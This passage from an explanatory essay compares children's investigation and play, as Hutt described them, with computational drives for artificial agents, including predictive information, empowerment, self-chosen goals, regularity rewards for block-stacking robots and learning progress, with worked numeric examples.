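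The measure does less well with particular games. Hutt counted leaning on the lever to keep the bell ringing as play, but a steady ring scores 0. A familiar room is both varied and predictable, so the children would score above 0 if they were looking round it as they leaned. But all of that score would come from the room, which they could have looked at without leaning on the lever.

The silent box with visible counters is also a problem for the measure. A child who pushed the lever 64 times and could tell every reading apart would see 64 different readings, each following from the last, which makes 6 bits. That is far more than the score for patting a lever to ring a bell, yet children hardly played with that box either. Perhaps one changed number looks much like another to a three-year-old, and the score is close to 0. The score depends on how finely we assume the child distinguishes what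 it sees, which the measure does not specify.

Predictive information also does not decrease with repetition. A fixed cycle of four effects yields 2 bits however often the agent repeats it, but the children's play with the noisy box was declining by the sixth session.

Another difficulty is that if a child picks one of the four effects at random each time, successive effects are unrelated and the score is 0, even though the child knows exactly what each push will do. If the past includes the child's own choice as well as the last effect, the score is 2 bits. Little and Sommer report that Still's *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning* (2007) extended a related method to include actions. Some such change seems necessary for a model of play, since Hughes found that children's acts follow one another less predictably in play than in exploration.

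Little and Sommer treated "play (or diversive exploration)" as one thing, and predictive information fits diversive exploration somewhat better. A student in the isolation experiment who knew the old stock-market report almost by heart could predict its varied words, so hearing it again would score well, while silence would score 0. But bored people also welcome surprises, which Berlyne included in diversive exploration and which lower predictive information.

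### Empowerment

Hutt's question for play was "what can I do with this object?", and empowerment is close to a direct answer. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, credit the measure to Klyubin and colleagues, who introduced it in 2005. For an agent in state s,

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is what it senses afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much the result reveals about which action the agent took. The maximum is over every way the agent could divide its choices among its actions.

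If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A child who attends only to sounds can make Hutt's noisy box produce a bell, a buzzer or silence, so empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The silent box allows only silence, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Children played with the noisy box and left the silent one alone, as the measure predicts.

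Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose one button should ring a bell and another should sound a buzzer, but each produces the other's sound one time in ten. Empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, and it reaches 0 if both buttons produce either sound half the time. A flickering screen that the agent cannot affect adds no empowerment. A remote control that jumps to a random channel gives at most 1 bit, however many channels there are, because the agent chooses only whether to change the channel. A remote with a working button for each of four channels gives 2 bits.

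Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 squares in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Its empowerment over five moves ranged from 3.46 bits at the worst position, where it could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits at the best, where it could reach 46. In another grid, an agent that could both see and push a box had higher empowerment near the box, because two routes to the same square could leave the box in different places. If the agent could push the box but not see it, the box made no difference. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's way.

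These results fit toys well, since a child needs both to affect a toy and to notice the effect. They also show the same weakness as the visible counters. A child who feels the lever's position as well as hearing the sounds can produce five outcomes with either box, including doing nothing, so each box is worth 2.32 bits. Predicting that the children would prefer the noisy box requires assuming that sounds matter more to them than the feel of a lever.

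A more basic problem is that empowerment concerns what an agent could do. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. An agent that maximised empowerment would go to Hutt's box and stay within reach of the lever, but it would have no reason to ring the bell, whereas the children rang it again and again. Empowerment may therefore explain which toys children choose better than it explains what they do with them. Salge and colleagues say they did not design it for exploration either, since an agent that already has plenty of influence has no need to learn more.

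Some evidence suggests that people seek empowerment. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, cite a study in which players of the game Little Alchemy seemed to prefer moves that would give them more possible moves later. In their own study, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to twenty minutes without any goal or score. Players who progressed further had met a greater variety of situations and had higher empowerment, but they had not gained more information per move. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily.

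This is weaker support than it seems. Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment from the moves each person had made and added it up over all the situations the person had met. They treated untried actions as having random results. A player who unlocked more of the game had usually met more situations and tried more actions in them, so some of the correlation follows from the method. The steady rise also follows partly from the method. They also did not separate inspecting things from playing with them, so the order of the two curves does not show that investigation gave way to play.

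### Agents that choose their own goals

One way to make an agent use its influence is to reward it for producing different results on purpose. In "skill discovery", the agent picks a skill at random, say number 5 of 8, and acts. A second program tries to identify the skill from the agent's behaviour, and the agent gets more reward the easier this is. The agent therefore has to act, but each number comes to stand for a particular behaviour only through practice.

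Other agents choose goals that describe something, such as a block on a shelf. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call agents "autotelic" if they generate their own goals and learning signals, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". The agent's controller receives the goal along with what the agent observes, so the same network can learn to ring a bell or push a truck. For a goal g, the simplest reward is

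r_g = 1 if the agent has reached g, and 0 otherwise

The agent chooses a goal, tries to reach it, checks whether it succeeded, and learns from the attempt. It then chooses another.

In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan placed this approach in a wider scheme that, as *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* explains, separates knowledge-based from competence-based motivation. Knowledge-based rewards concern how well an agent can model its surroundings, for example how fast its predictions are improving. Competence-based rewards concern what it can do. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* links competence-based motivation to an agent's ability to change the world and to its success in reaching goals. An agent can have the knowledge without the competence, as when a child knows exactly what a spinning top does but cannot spin one.

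This contrast resembles Hutt's two questions, though the match depends on how the agent chooses its goals. Some programs choose goals they are unlikely to achieve, and others choose goals at which they are improving. Suppose an agent rings a bell on 19 of 20 attempts, both this week and last. It stacked two blocks 6 times in 20 last week and 9 times in 20 this week, and it has never managed to balance a ball on a needle. An agent that chooses unlikely goals will keep trying to balance the ball, which is the competence-based version of the random-noise trap. An agent that follows learning progress will practise stacking, because its success rate there rose by 0.15.

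In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) relate agents that set their own goals to children's exploratory play. They argue that a good agent should ignore what is random or impossible and use each skill as a step towards the next. The agent makes its own curriculum, moving from easy goals to harder ones until it has mastered everything it can.

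An agent that follows learning progress stops ringing the bell once it can ring it reliably, but Hutt's children did most of their ringing after that point. The agent's behaviour is closer to what Hutt later called productive activity, which she did not count as play. The agent would also have little reason to take the long way round a spiral, as several of Chu and Schulz's children did, unless walking it was still improving some skill. Choosing its own goals is therefore not enough to make an agent playful. It would also need a way of choosing goals that does not depend on improvement, such as picking some at random or because they are odd.

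Lidayan and colleagues found tentative evidence that stating goals matters in children's play. They recorded what players said to themselves and used a language model to mark remarks that expressed a goal or asked a question. Among the ten children who spoke enough to include, those who expressed goals more often unlocked more of the game (ρ = 0.8), while asking questions had no measurable association with progress. With so few children, the true correlation for goals could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. It could also reflect experience, since children who already knew Minecraft may have played better and had more goals to name. The language model classified one player's wish to find out what happens when the character dies as a goal, although it is investigation by Hutt's definition.

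### Free play in a robot

Roboticists use "free play" for a period in which a robot practises without a task. In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) worked with a simulated robot arm and six blocks on a table. In an earlier version, the robot's only reward was disagreement among the predictions of an ensemble of models, the usual estimate of information gain in large networks. The robot tended to throw, flip and poke the blocks, because a small difference in a throw leads to a very different landing, so the models' predictions keep differing. A standing tower is easy to predict and earns little of this reward, so the robots seldom learned to build.

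Children do learn to build. Sancaktar and colleagues point to research in which two-year-olds moved from random actions on objects to making stable constructions, and five-year-olds built with alignment and symmetry. They gave the robot a second reward for regular arrangements. The program lists how every pair of blocks is placed relative to each other, rounded to a grid, and calculates

r_regularity = Σ p(x) · log p(x)

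where p(x) is the share of pairs with relation x. This is uncertainty with its sign reversed, so it is highest when the same relation keeps recurring.

If three blocks lie scattered, with a different relation between each pair, the reward is −log₂ 3 ≈ −1.58. In an evenly spaced row, two of the three pairs are one step apart and the third is two steps apart, so the reward is −0.92. In a tower, all three blocks have the same horizontal position, so every pair has the same relation and the reward is 0, the highest possible.

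The robot's full reward was r_regularity + 0.1 · r_disagreement. After free play, Sancaktar and colleagues gave the robot tasks it had not practised for, and it planned each one with the model it had learned. They ran every version five times.

| Task | Both rewards | Regularity alone | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of three blocks | 75% | 64% | 40% |
| Two towers of two | 77% | 62% | 52% |
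| Pyramid of five | 49% | 25% | 14% |
| Pyramid of six | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Moving six blocks to set places | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| Throwing four blocks | 32% | 21% | 49% |
| Flipping four blocks | 63% | 65% | 73% |

The regularity reward nearly doubled success with towers of three but made the robot worse at throwing. What a robot practises in free play affects what it can do later, and no single reward was best for every task. Even the combined version was far from perfect, whereas a planner that used the simulator instead of a learned model built the pyramid of six 81% of the time.

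When rewarded only for regularity, the robot sometimes lined up the blocks and then left them alone for the rest of the session, because any movement would spoil the pattern. Adding disagreement to the reward gave it a reason to disturb the pattern. Children seem to enjoy both building a tower and knocking it down, though the crash may not surprise them.

The robot preferred towers partly because Sancaktar and colleagues measured regularity only on horizontal positions. They point out that a tower and a row on the table would have scored the same if they had included height. The rule also produced behavior they had not specified. When they put a small pyramid beyond the robot's reach and let the robot plan with the true simulator, it built a matching pyramid in 11 of 15 attempts, because repeating an existing pattern increases regularity. The robot had only a preference for recurring distances,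 although its behavior resembled a child copying a friend's tower.

Most of this is not play in Hutt's sense. The disagreement reward is a form of investigation, and Pellegrini counted building separately from play with objects.

In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed rule with a judgement learned from people. They showed GPT-4 pairs of images from an agent's earlier exploration and asked which was more interesting. They used its answers to train a reward, and the agent learned to predict that reward for situations it only imagined. The agent moves towards interesting situations, then gives more weight to disagreement so that it tries something new. At a simulated desk with a drawer, buttons and blocks, it handled most of the objects more often than Plan2Explore, which mostly stretched the arm. The comparison is based on three runs of each method.

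The interest reward alone again led to a standstill. In a game where the agent had to carry a key to a chest, an agent without the disagreement reward often fetched the key and then stayed beside the chest. Being there with the key earned the interest reward, while opening the chest ended the game. An agent with both rewards opened the chest more often.

Sancaktar and colleagues compare GPT-4 to the adults whose activities children bring into their play. The comparison is reasonable for interests that children borrow from adults, since GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But children also invent goals that no adult would find interesting, and a reward trained on common sense probably discourages those.

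Recent work on robots that practise without a task includes *PlayWorld* (2026), which is about learning a robot's world model from "autonomous play". Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They gave otherwise similar agents 24 different intrinsic rewards, then tested how useful each agent's world model was for new tasks. Curiosity rewards, such as prediction error and disagreement, did best overall, although no single reward was best everywhere. Competence rewards, which include empowerment and skill discovery, did badly when the agents had to work from images. In Craftax, an image-based game of gathering and crafting, the best curiosity reward reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game itself. Many rewards for competence or for varied situations gave no benefit there, though they beat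 random exploration when the agents could sense their own joints.

Keller and colleagues suspect that the competence methods struggle to estimate mutual information from images. Their test also left out much of what competence rewards are meant to teach. They kept each agent's model of the world but trained a new controller for every task, so an agent got no credit for its skills, only for what its model had learned while it acquired them. They acknowledge that an agent that could plan with its learned skills might do better on long tasks. Competence rewards may still be good for teaching skills, even if they are poor for building a model.

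### Pretence and enjoyment

None of these methods accounts for pretend play, because predictive information and empowerment depend only on what the child does and senses. A child who holds a banana to one ear and chats to an imaginary grandmother may produce the same sights and sounds as one reciting a conversation from memory, in which case both get the same score. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) builds this omission into its definition of intrinsic motivation. It counts an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing information from different stimuli, whatever they mean, and so leaves out the meaning that makes the banana a telephone.

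An agent with self-chosen goals comes closer to pretend play, because its goal could be stated in words, such as "phone Grandma with the banana". But the agent has to check whether it has reached its goal, and it is hard to say what would count as success, because the call connects to nobody and the child knows it. Designers could let the agent decide that the call went well, but then it could collect the reward without doing anything.

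Aubret and colleagues also define intrinsic motivation more simply as doing something for its inherent satisfaction. Their example is a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting, while a classmate does it for the grade. In a learning program, the "satisfaction" is only a reward, which works whether or not anything like enjoyment goes with it. A program rewarded for stacking blocks need not show the laughter or ease that adults look for when judging whether a child is playing.

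Lidayan and colleagues cite a finding that might connect the formulas with feeling. Melnikoff and colleagues found in 2022 that maximising empowerment went with the experience of "flow", in which a person becomes absorbed in an activity. Flow may describe what a climber or a chess player experiences, but Hutt's children concentrated while investigating and relaxed while playing. If flow is a kind of enjoyment, it is probably not the kind a child gets from racing past a box with a truck and ringing the bell on the way.

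## Combining the two drives in one agent

Information gain runs out as an agent's model becomes accurate, which is just when predictive information can be high. Little and Sommer therefore suggested adding the two quantities, so that the agent's reward would be

r = information gain + predictive information

In their closing discussion, they hypothesized that the agent would move smoothly from investigating the world to rehearsing what it had learned, as children move from investigation to play. They did not simulate the sum of the two drives in either the 2011 preprint or the 2013 article.

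Nobody else appears to have simulated the combination either. *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (2013) is about adding predictive information to the reward for an outside task. *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents* (2016) multiplied the two and found that a suitable amount of predictive information improved learning considerably. It also warns that many behaviours with high predictive information may do badly at a given task. Neither design includes information gain. Sancaktar and colleagues came closer with a block-stacking robot, adding a reward for regular patterns to a form of information gain. But a motionless row of blocks scores well for regularity and has no predictive information, since nothing changes.

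### A lever with four effects

A small example shows how the sum would behave. Suppose a child can push a lever in four directions, and each direction always produces its own effect: a bell, a buzzer, a light or a click. An agent with a flat prior starts by giving each effect a probability of 1/4, whichever way it pushes. After one push, it gives the effect it has just seen a probability of 2/5 and each of the others 1/5 for that direction. The predicted information gain from the first push is therefore

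2/5 · log₂(8/5) + 3/5 · log₂(4/5) ≈ 0.078 bits

For predictive information, we can use the version that counts the agent's own push as part of the past. If the agent pushes in all four directions equally often, this is

PI = H(effect) − H(effect | push)

The agent has to calculate this from its own estimates. At first it makes the same prediction for every direction, so its pushes seem to determine nothing, and the result is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. After n pushes in each direction, it gives the right effect a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4), and the result rises towards 2 bits.

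| Pushes already made in each direction | Information gain from the next push | Predictive information, by the agent's estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.004 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 1.45 | 1.46 |

The shift happens only if predictive information is calculated from the agent's estimate of the toy's probabilities. The true probabilities would give a constant 2 bits from the first push onward. Little and Sommer calculated a similar quantity from the true probabilities in their preprint, but only to measure how much control an agent has in each kind of simulated world.

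### The sum and Hutt's children

The sum agrees with Hutt's observation that investigation fades, since the agent learns less from each push than from the one before. Lever movements with the silent box fell exponentially, but the agent's gain takes longer to halve each time, first two rounds of pushes, then about three more, then about four more. This difference would be hard to detect from six session averages.

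The sum also explains why the children left the silent box alone. If all four directions produce silence, the agent learns this just as quickly, but predictive information stays at zero because its pushes never change the outcome. Both terms end near zero, so the agent has no reason to stay.

However, the difference in size between the two terms causes a problem. A new lever is worth 0.078 bits, while a familiar toy with four effects is worth almost 2 bits. An agent in Hutt's room would therefore keep playing with a familiar toy and ignore the new box, whereas most of the children went straight to the box. Multiplying information gain by 26 would make the new lever slightly more attractive than the old toy. But after one push in each direction, the lever would be worth only about 1.5 bits, and the agent would go back to the old toy with most of its learning about the lever still to do.

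An agent that plans ahead might persist, because learning about the lever now would let it play with the lever later. But planning is difficult because both terms change as the agent learns. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) notes that intrinsic rewards in general have this problem, since they depend on the data the agent has collected so far.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe an imaginary machine that makes the imbalance worse. Its alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between "inspection", which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display, and "play", which keeps the display responding to the machine's buttons. They prove that agents maximising surprise or empowerment always choose play. An agent with a counting bonus also chooses play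 if it acts for at least 64 steps.

Adding information gain to empowerment would not change the choice of an agent that acts for long enough. Under these assumptions, there are only 2 bits to learn about the alarm, while the display gives the agent 1 bit of influence at every other step. After four steps, the total influence equals all the information there is to gain. Giving information gain a larger weight only postpones that point. The permanent choice is artificial, since a child can put a game down and go back to inspecting, but the same problem arises whenever a reward that runs out is added to one that does not.

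Adding predictive information does not help to explain the return to investigation after a discovery either. If a direction that has rung the bell eight times now produces a click, the information gain from another push that way still falls slightly. The agent's estimate of its control also drops a little, so predictive information falls from 0.79 to 0.75 bits. A push in a newly discovered fifth direction would again be worth about 0.08 bits, but a designer would have to let the agent extend its list of actions.

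Nor does the sum predict that play fades. Repetition does not lower predictive information, so the agent would play with the lever for ever.

### Learning progress as the only drive

An agent may not need two drives to go through stages. One alternative is to reward only learning progress, which for predictions is

learning progress = average error a while ago − average error now

If a robot used to wrongly predict the result of a bite 8 times in 10 and now does so 5 times in 10, its progress is 0.3. Television "snow" is as hard to predict now as before, so watching it gives no progress. In *The Playground Experiment* (2004), Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with an early model of this kind, published in 1991, but note that researchers had tested such models only in controlled settings without noise.

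They also found that a robot can seem to be learning when it isn't. If it compares its latest error with the one just before, it can look at the snow and then shut its eyes, and its error drops to zero every time. Their program therefore compares errors only within similar situations. It starts with all situations in one group and splits any group that has stored more than 50 examples in two. Each group keeps its own record of errors. The robot usually chooses the action whose group it expects to bring the most progress, but about one time in five it acts at random.

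Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, give the fullest account of the experiment. They put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bite or bash, and it sensed only whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth or faced something that was swinging. At first it acted at random. It then went through these stages:

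- looking around;
- biting in all directions;
- bashing in all directions;
- looking around one of the toys;
- biting the toy that it could bite;
- bashing the toy that it could bash.

Each run took nearly a day, so the researchers trained a computer model on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran the experiment 200 times in simulation. The simulated robot eventually bit the right toy for biting repeatedly in every run, and bashed the right toy for bashing repeatedly in 78%. In 34% of runs, it first looked around, then bit and bashed indiscriminately, and then directed each action at the right toy.

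Nobody programmed these stages, but the choice of actions probably influenced their order. The robot set two numbers to look, three to bite and four to bash, so it had the most to learn about bashing. The toys also returned to rest after every action, which made learning quicker but prevented the robot from building one action on another the way the child with the truck did.

The robot repeats a successful bite only while its predictions are still improving. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) say in *Discovering communication* that such a robot must avoid situations that are already familiar. By Hutt's definition the robot is investigating throughout, even in the last stages, which might look like play to an observer. It would leave the noisy box at about the point where the children began to play.

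Learning progress explains the loss of interest that the sum cannot. It also gives an agent a reason to return after a discovery, though perhaps not at once. When something unexpected happens, the average error rises and learning progress becomes negative, so the robot would first turn away. The lever would attract it again only after some random tries, when its errors began to fall. Hutt's children, however, went back to investigating straight away.

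Other single rewards can also produce stages of behaviour. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018) describes a simulated agent that looks for events its model will predict badly. It first learned how its own movements changed what it saw, and later began to pay attention to objects and interact with them. So stages of behaviour in a robot or a child are not evidence of two drives.

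### Making something to learn

The cognitive scientist Marc Malmdorf Andersen and his colleagues explain play with a single drive that does not end when a toy is familiar. In their theory, people enjoy reducing uncertainty faster than they expected to. Deterding, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering uncertainty*, apply it to video games. Roughly,

enjoyment = actual rate of improvement − expected rate of improvement

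where improvement means a fall in prediction error. Suppose a child expects to improve by 2 points a minute and improves by 3. The child enjoys this at first but soon comes to expect 3 points, and the same progress then gives no pleasure. The child can look for something else to learn, or make the familiar thing uncertain again. According to Big Think, which interviewed Andersen, he and his co-authors see exploring as finding uncertainty to reduce and playing as creating it. For example, children who know what it feels like to go down a slide often become more interested in climbing up it.

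The theory fits Hutt's results well. A child who knows what the lever does can make a game of ringing the bell while running past with a truck, which is hard to do at first. The silent box gives the child little to build such a game on. Once the child masters the game, improvement stops and play fades. A discovery creates new uncertainty, and the child goes back to investigating.

Some of the children's play fits less well. A child who leans on the lever to keep the bell ringing creates hardly any uncertainty. Elizabeth Bonawitz, who studies children's learning at Harvard, told Big Think that a baby playing peekaboo may mainly want to bond with its mother rather than find out whose face is behind the hands.

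The theory is also hard to refute unless researchers measure what people expect. Deterding and colleagues use it to explain why people enjoy evenly matched games, games that need almost no input and games in which they fail repeatedly. But a researcher can account for almost any enjoyable game by supposing that the player expected to improve more slowly than they did. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment.

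*Playfulness and the meaningful life* attributes the enjoyment of both learning and play to reducing uncertainty, or to reducing it better than expected. If this is right, Hutt was wrong that investigation and play have different motives, and the two would differ only in whether the child finds the uncertainty or creates it.

### Two kinds of novelty, and boredom

Other designers combine two measures of novelty. According to Wu, Berlyne distinguished short-term novelty, when an animal encountered something only minutes ago, from long-term novelty, when it has not encountered the thing for some time, usually days. Never Give Up, a game-playing agent that DeepMind published in 2020, uses a similar division. Its first signal is high when a situation differs from those the agent remembers from earlier in the same game, and the agent clears this memory before the next game. Its second signal is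 high when a situation is unusual compared with everything the agent has seen in training. The agent multiplies the first signal by a number between 1 and 5 that it calculates from the second.

The multiplier never falls below 1, so the agent explores familiar places again at the start of each new game. This resembles the octopuses that lost interest in a floating bottle during each trial and recovered it by the next. The designers built the first signal to concentrate on what the agent can affect, which gives the agent some reason to prefer a toy that responds to it. But the signal fades as situations repeat within a game, so the agent would have little reason to ring the same bell over and over, as some of the children did.

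Boredom can also be a separate part of the design. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* treats boredom as a punishing process that works in the opposite way to curiosity and play, and suggests that it could arise as an animal gets used to rewards it can predict. A simple way to add this to Little and Sommer's sum is to make predictive information worth 5% less with each round of pushes:

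r = information gain + 0.95ⁿ · predictive information

With the four-effect lever, the second term is 0.37 bits after 4 rounds, peaks at 0.55 after 11 and falls to 0.28 after 32. This is the rise and fall that Hutt suspected in children's play. But the 5% rate is invented, and a different rate could put the peak almost anywhere. Matching the children would require estimating the rate from their play with one toy and using it to predict correctly when they tire of another. The agent's interest would also have to recover between sessions.

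A designer could also have the agent switch between two modes instead of adding two rewards. *The GummiArm Project* describes a robot arm that pulled on a baby toy and watched the result. The program alternated between trying new movements and repeating those that had increased what the researchers called "visual reward". Switching kept the arm from getting stuck in either mode, and the arm found a stable sequence of movements without trying every possible one. This was a small test, because the arm could move at only one joint. The program also relied on a reward for what the arm saw, which a child playing with a toy may not need.

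### Telling a sum, a switch and a single drive apart

Group averages will not distinguish these designs, because in all of them investigation can fall and behavior that looks like play can then rise. Experiments that change the toy or what the child knows would be more informative.

| Test | Sum | Switch | Learning progress alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult first shows the child everything the toy does | Play at once | Play at once | Little interest |
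| Midway through investigation, an effect the child has already found becomes more exciting | Investigation ends sooner | No change until the child has finished | No change once the child has got used to it |
| Close recording of each child | Gradual change, with mixtures | Abrupt change | Change follows improvement |

The demonstration is the best test of learning progress if the toy takes no skill to work. A child who has seen the bell and buzzer several times has almost nothing to learn from pushing the lever, so if the child kept pushing it, that would count against learning progress as the only drive. It would be weaker evidence against Andersen's theory, because the child could still make up a game. In Schulz and Bonawitz's experiment, children who had seen what each lever did mostly preferred a new box, as learning progress predicts. But they had only a minute to play, with a new toy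 beside them, so the experiment shows little about whether they would otherwise have gone on to play with the old one.

Observations of families give some reason to doubt a drive to avoid the familiar. *Sampling statistics are like story creation* reports that parents and toddlers kept returning to old toys while continually adding new ones. Learning progress alone doesn't easily explain the returns, unless the toddlers were still learning from the old toys. The parents may also have chosen some of the toys.

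Changing the appeal of a known effect would help to show whether children add the two drives together or switch between them. Suppose the bell becomes much louder for some children, chosen at random, before they have discovered the buzzer. If the drives are added, the more appealing bell competes with the directions they have not tried, so they should find the buzzer later than the other children. If they switch to play only when little is left to learn, the louder bell should not delay them, apart from the brief surprise. Adding the drives could explain why one boy in Hutt's study started a game and never found the buzzer, but he may also have switched early because he thought he knew the toy.

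If a child switches between investigation and play, gaze, facial expression and heart-rate variability should change together within a few seconds. Close recording would show whether they do. Hutt described an intermediate stage, in which children kept handling the box while looking at other things, that looks more like a mixture of investigation and play. But Hutt's observers noted behaviour only every ten seconds, and a child who switched back and forth several times in that interval could have looked the same.

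## Do artificial agents need both?

Even if children turned out to have two separate drives, an engineer could ask why a program should have either. The argument that it should have both rests on four premises:

1. An agent that must cope with unforeseen tasks has to learn what the things around it do.
2. It also needs a repertoire, meaning a stock of things it can reliably do.
3. Rewarding an agent for one of these does not reliably produce the other.
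4. Nothing cheaper, such as human data, assigned tasks or larger models, supplies what is missing.

If all four hold, a capable agent needs investigation and something like play. The strength of this conclusion depends on what "need" means. An agent may be unable to become capable without both drives, or it may become capable but learn more slowly or less efficiently. It may also do equally well without them and merely behave unlike a child. A robot that learned to stack blocks on command without ever playing would refute the claim that play is indispensable, but it might still have learned faster with play.

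### Learning what things do

Little and Sommer's simulated agents support this premise, since what they learned by exploring for information alone later helped them with navigation and reward.

Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, found something similar in children. The children moved through a three-dimensional maze on a screen, using a controller with the same four moves that a program would have. They first explored the maze freely and then looked for a "gummy" in a maze with the same layout. Children who had seen about 22% of the maze while exploring took 95 steps on average to find the gummy, while those who had seen about 44% took 89 and those who had seen up to 71% took 66.

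These were early results, and the researchers had not assigned the children to explore more or less. A child who handles the controller well will cover more of the maze and also reach the gummy sooner, so skill could account for some of the difference. In a second experiment, with children aged four to six, some mazes had a trail of small rewards leading to the goal. Early data suggested that children in these mazes explored less, as the researchers expected. But when the researchers later blocked the best route, the children who had explored less did no worse, which is weak evidence against the idea that free exploration prepares a child for surprises.

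Another objection is that an agent with a task will investigate without any special drive to do so. Suppose an agent knows that one lever pays a point 60% of the time. It knows nothing about a second lever, so its best guess is 50%. With a single pull left, it should choose the lever it knows. With more pulls left, it can try the unknown lever once. If that pays, the agent's estimate for the lever rises to two thirds and it stays there. If not, it goes back. The trial costs 0.1 points on average, and each later pull then earns

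½ · ⅔ + ½ · 0.6 ≈ 0.633

points instead of 0.6. The trial therefore pays for itself if more than three pulls will follow it. An agent that cares only about points will investigate for that reason alone.

But the same agent has no reason to find out what a third lever does if that lever gives no reward now, even though a later task may depend on it. This is why the premise includes unforeseen tasks.

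The agent could also wait until the task arrives and investigate then. This works when the agent has time to experiment and mistakes do no harm, as in a game with no time limit. It works badly when experiments take too long or a mistake does damage, as when a robot has to find out what a valve does during a leak. An agent always needs some knowledge of how things work, but in many settings a drive to collect it in advance only saves time.

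Much of the knowledge can also come from elsewhere. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy et al., 2022) reports how young children worked out which objects set off a machine. The children used a wider range of strategies than simple optimal models did, and the paper concludes that effective exploration requires rich prior knowledge in the form of "overhypotheses", or beliefs about what kind of rule to expect. For example, a child may learn from one toy that colour matters and shape does not. If a new toy might respond to any one of four colours or four shapes, there are eight possible rules, and finding the right one takes at least three yes-or-no tests. A child who expects a colour rule needs only two. Children get such expectations partly from earlier exploring, but a program could get them from reading.

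### Building a repertoire

A child can understand how a spinning top works and still be unable to spin it, so an artificial agent may also need practice as well as knowledge. The case for practice is strongest for agents with bodies, because small errors in a robot's model of its own hand add up during a fast movement.

The premise is weaker for agents that can plan. An agent that knows the rules of a game exactly can work out a winning sequence of moves the first time it needs one, without practice. But it may have to search a very large number of sequences. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 1.1 trillion ways to take twenty steps. An agent that already has four useful routines of five moves each has only 4⁴ = 256 ways to string them together. It will miss any solution that its routines do not cover, but where they fit, it has far less to search. Such routines therefore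 make an agent more efficient in games, and they may be indispensable for skilled movement.

Neither case shows that the repertoire has to come from play. A tennis player gets one from drills, which Hutt would have called productive activity. Agents need play only if assigned practice leaves out skills that self-chosen practice would have supplied.

### Whether one drive brings the other

The block-stacking robots described earlier are the clearest evidence that one drive does not produce the other, since those that sought only information learned to throw and flip blocks but seldom to build towers. In the Crafter study by Lidayan and colleagues, children gained as much information per move as adults but unlocked less of the game.

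One reason is that useless information is easy to collect. The researchers measured information by counting, so the first try of any action in any situation earned the same credit whether or not anything happened. A player could score well by trying every button on every tree. A more exact measure would have part of the same problem, because finding out that a button does nothing still counts as gaining information.

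They also trained programs to play the game, thirteen copies of each kind for a million moves:

- NovelD received a reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar situations;
- APT received a reward for the variety of situations it reached;
- a third agent received points for staying healthy and for the game's own achievements, such as making a tool.

Adults did better than NovelD and APT on all five of the study's exploration scores. The agent that received points for achievements did about as well as adults on the one score closest to its reward. APT did worse than the other trained agents on information gain, empowerment and even variety, which its reward was meant to increase. A reward may therefore fail to produce even the behaviour it was designed to encourage, which makes it harder to blame an agent's poor performance on the choice of drive.

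The results for NovelD partly contradict the premise. It reached about as much empowerment, or influence over the game, as the agent that received points for achievements. That was more than the children reached but less than the adults. So an agent that seeks only novelty can still gain some control.

The programs needed more than a hundred times as many moves as people to reach similar levels. But the programs began knowing nothing, while 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, which Crafter resembles. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent might do better if it pursued variety early and empowerment later. They did not train an agent on empowerment or on the combination, so their study leaves open whether two drives would work better than one.

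Two other possibilities weaken this premise. An agent driven only by learning progress still goes through stages. A task can also require both kinds of learning without rewarding either, as when a player must find out an unfamiliar game's rules and then use them to win. Researchers now test this second possibility mainly with language models.

### How language models explore

A language model learns to predict human writing, and its developers then train it further on tasks. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) examined whether such models explore when they face a new problem, without any change to their internal settings. Earlier work had shown that similar networks can do so after training on records of agents that explore, but it was unclear whether ordinary language models could.

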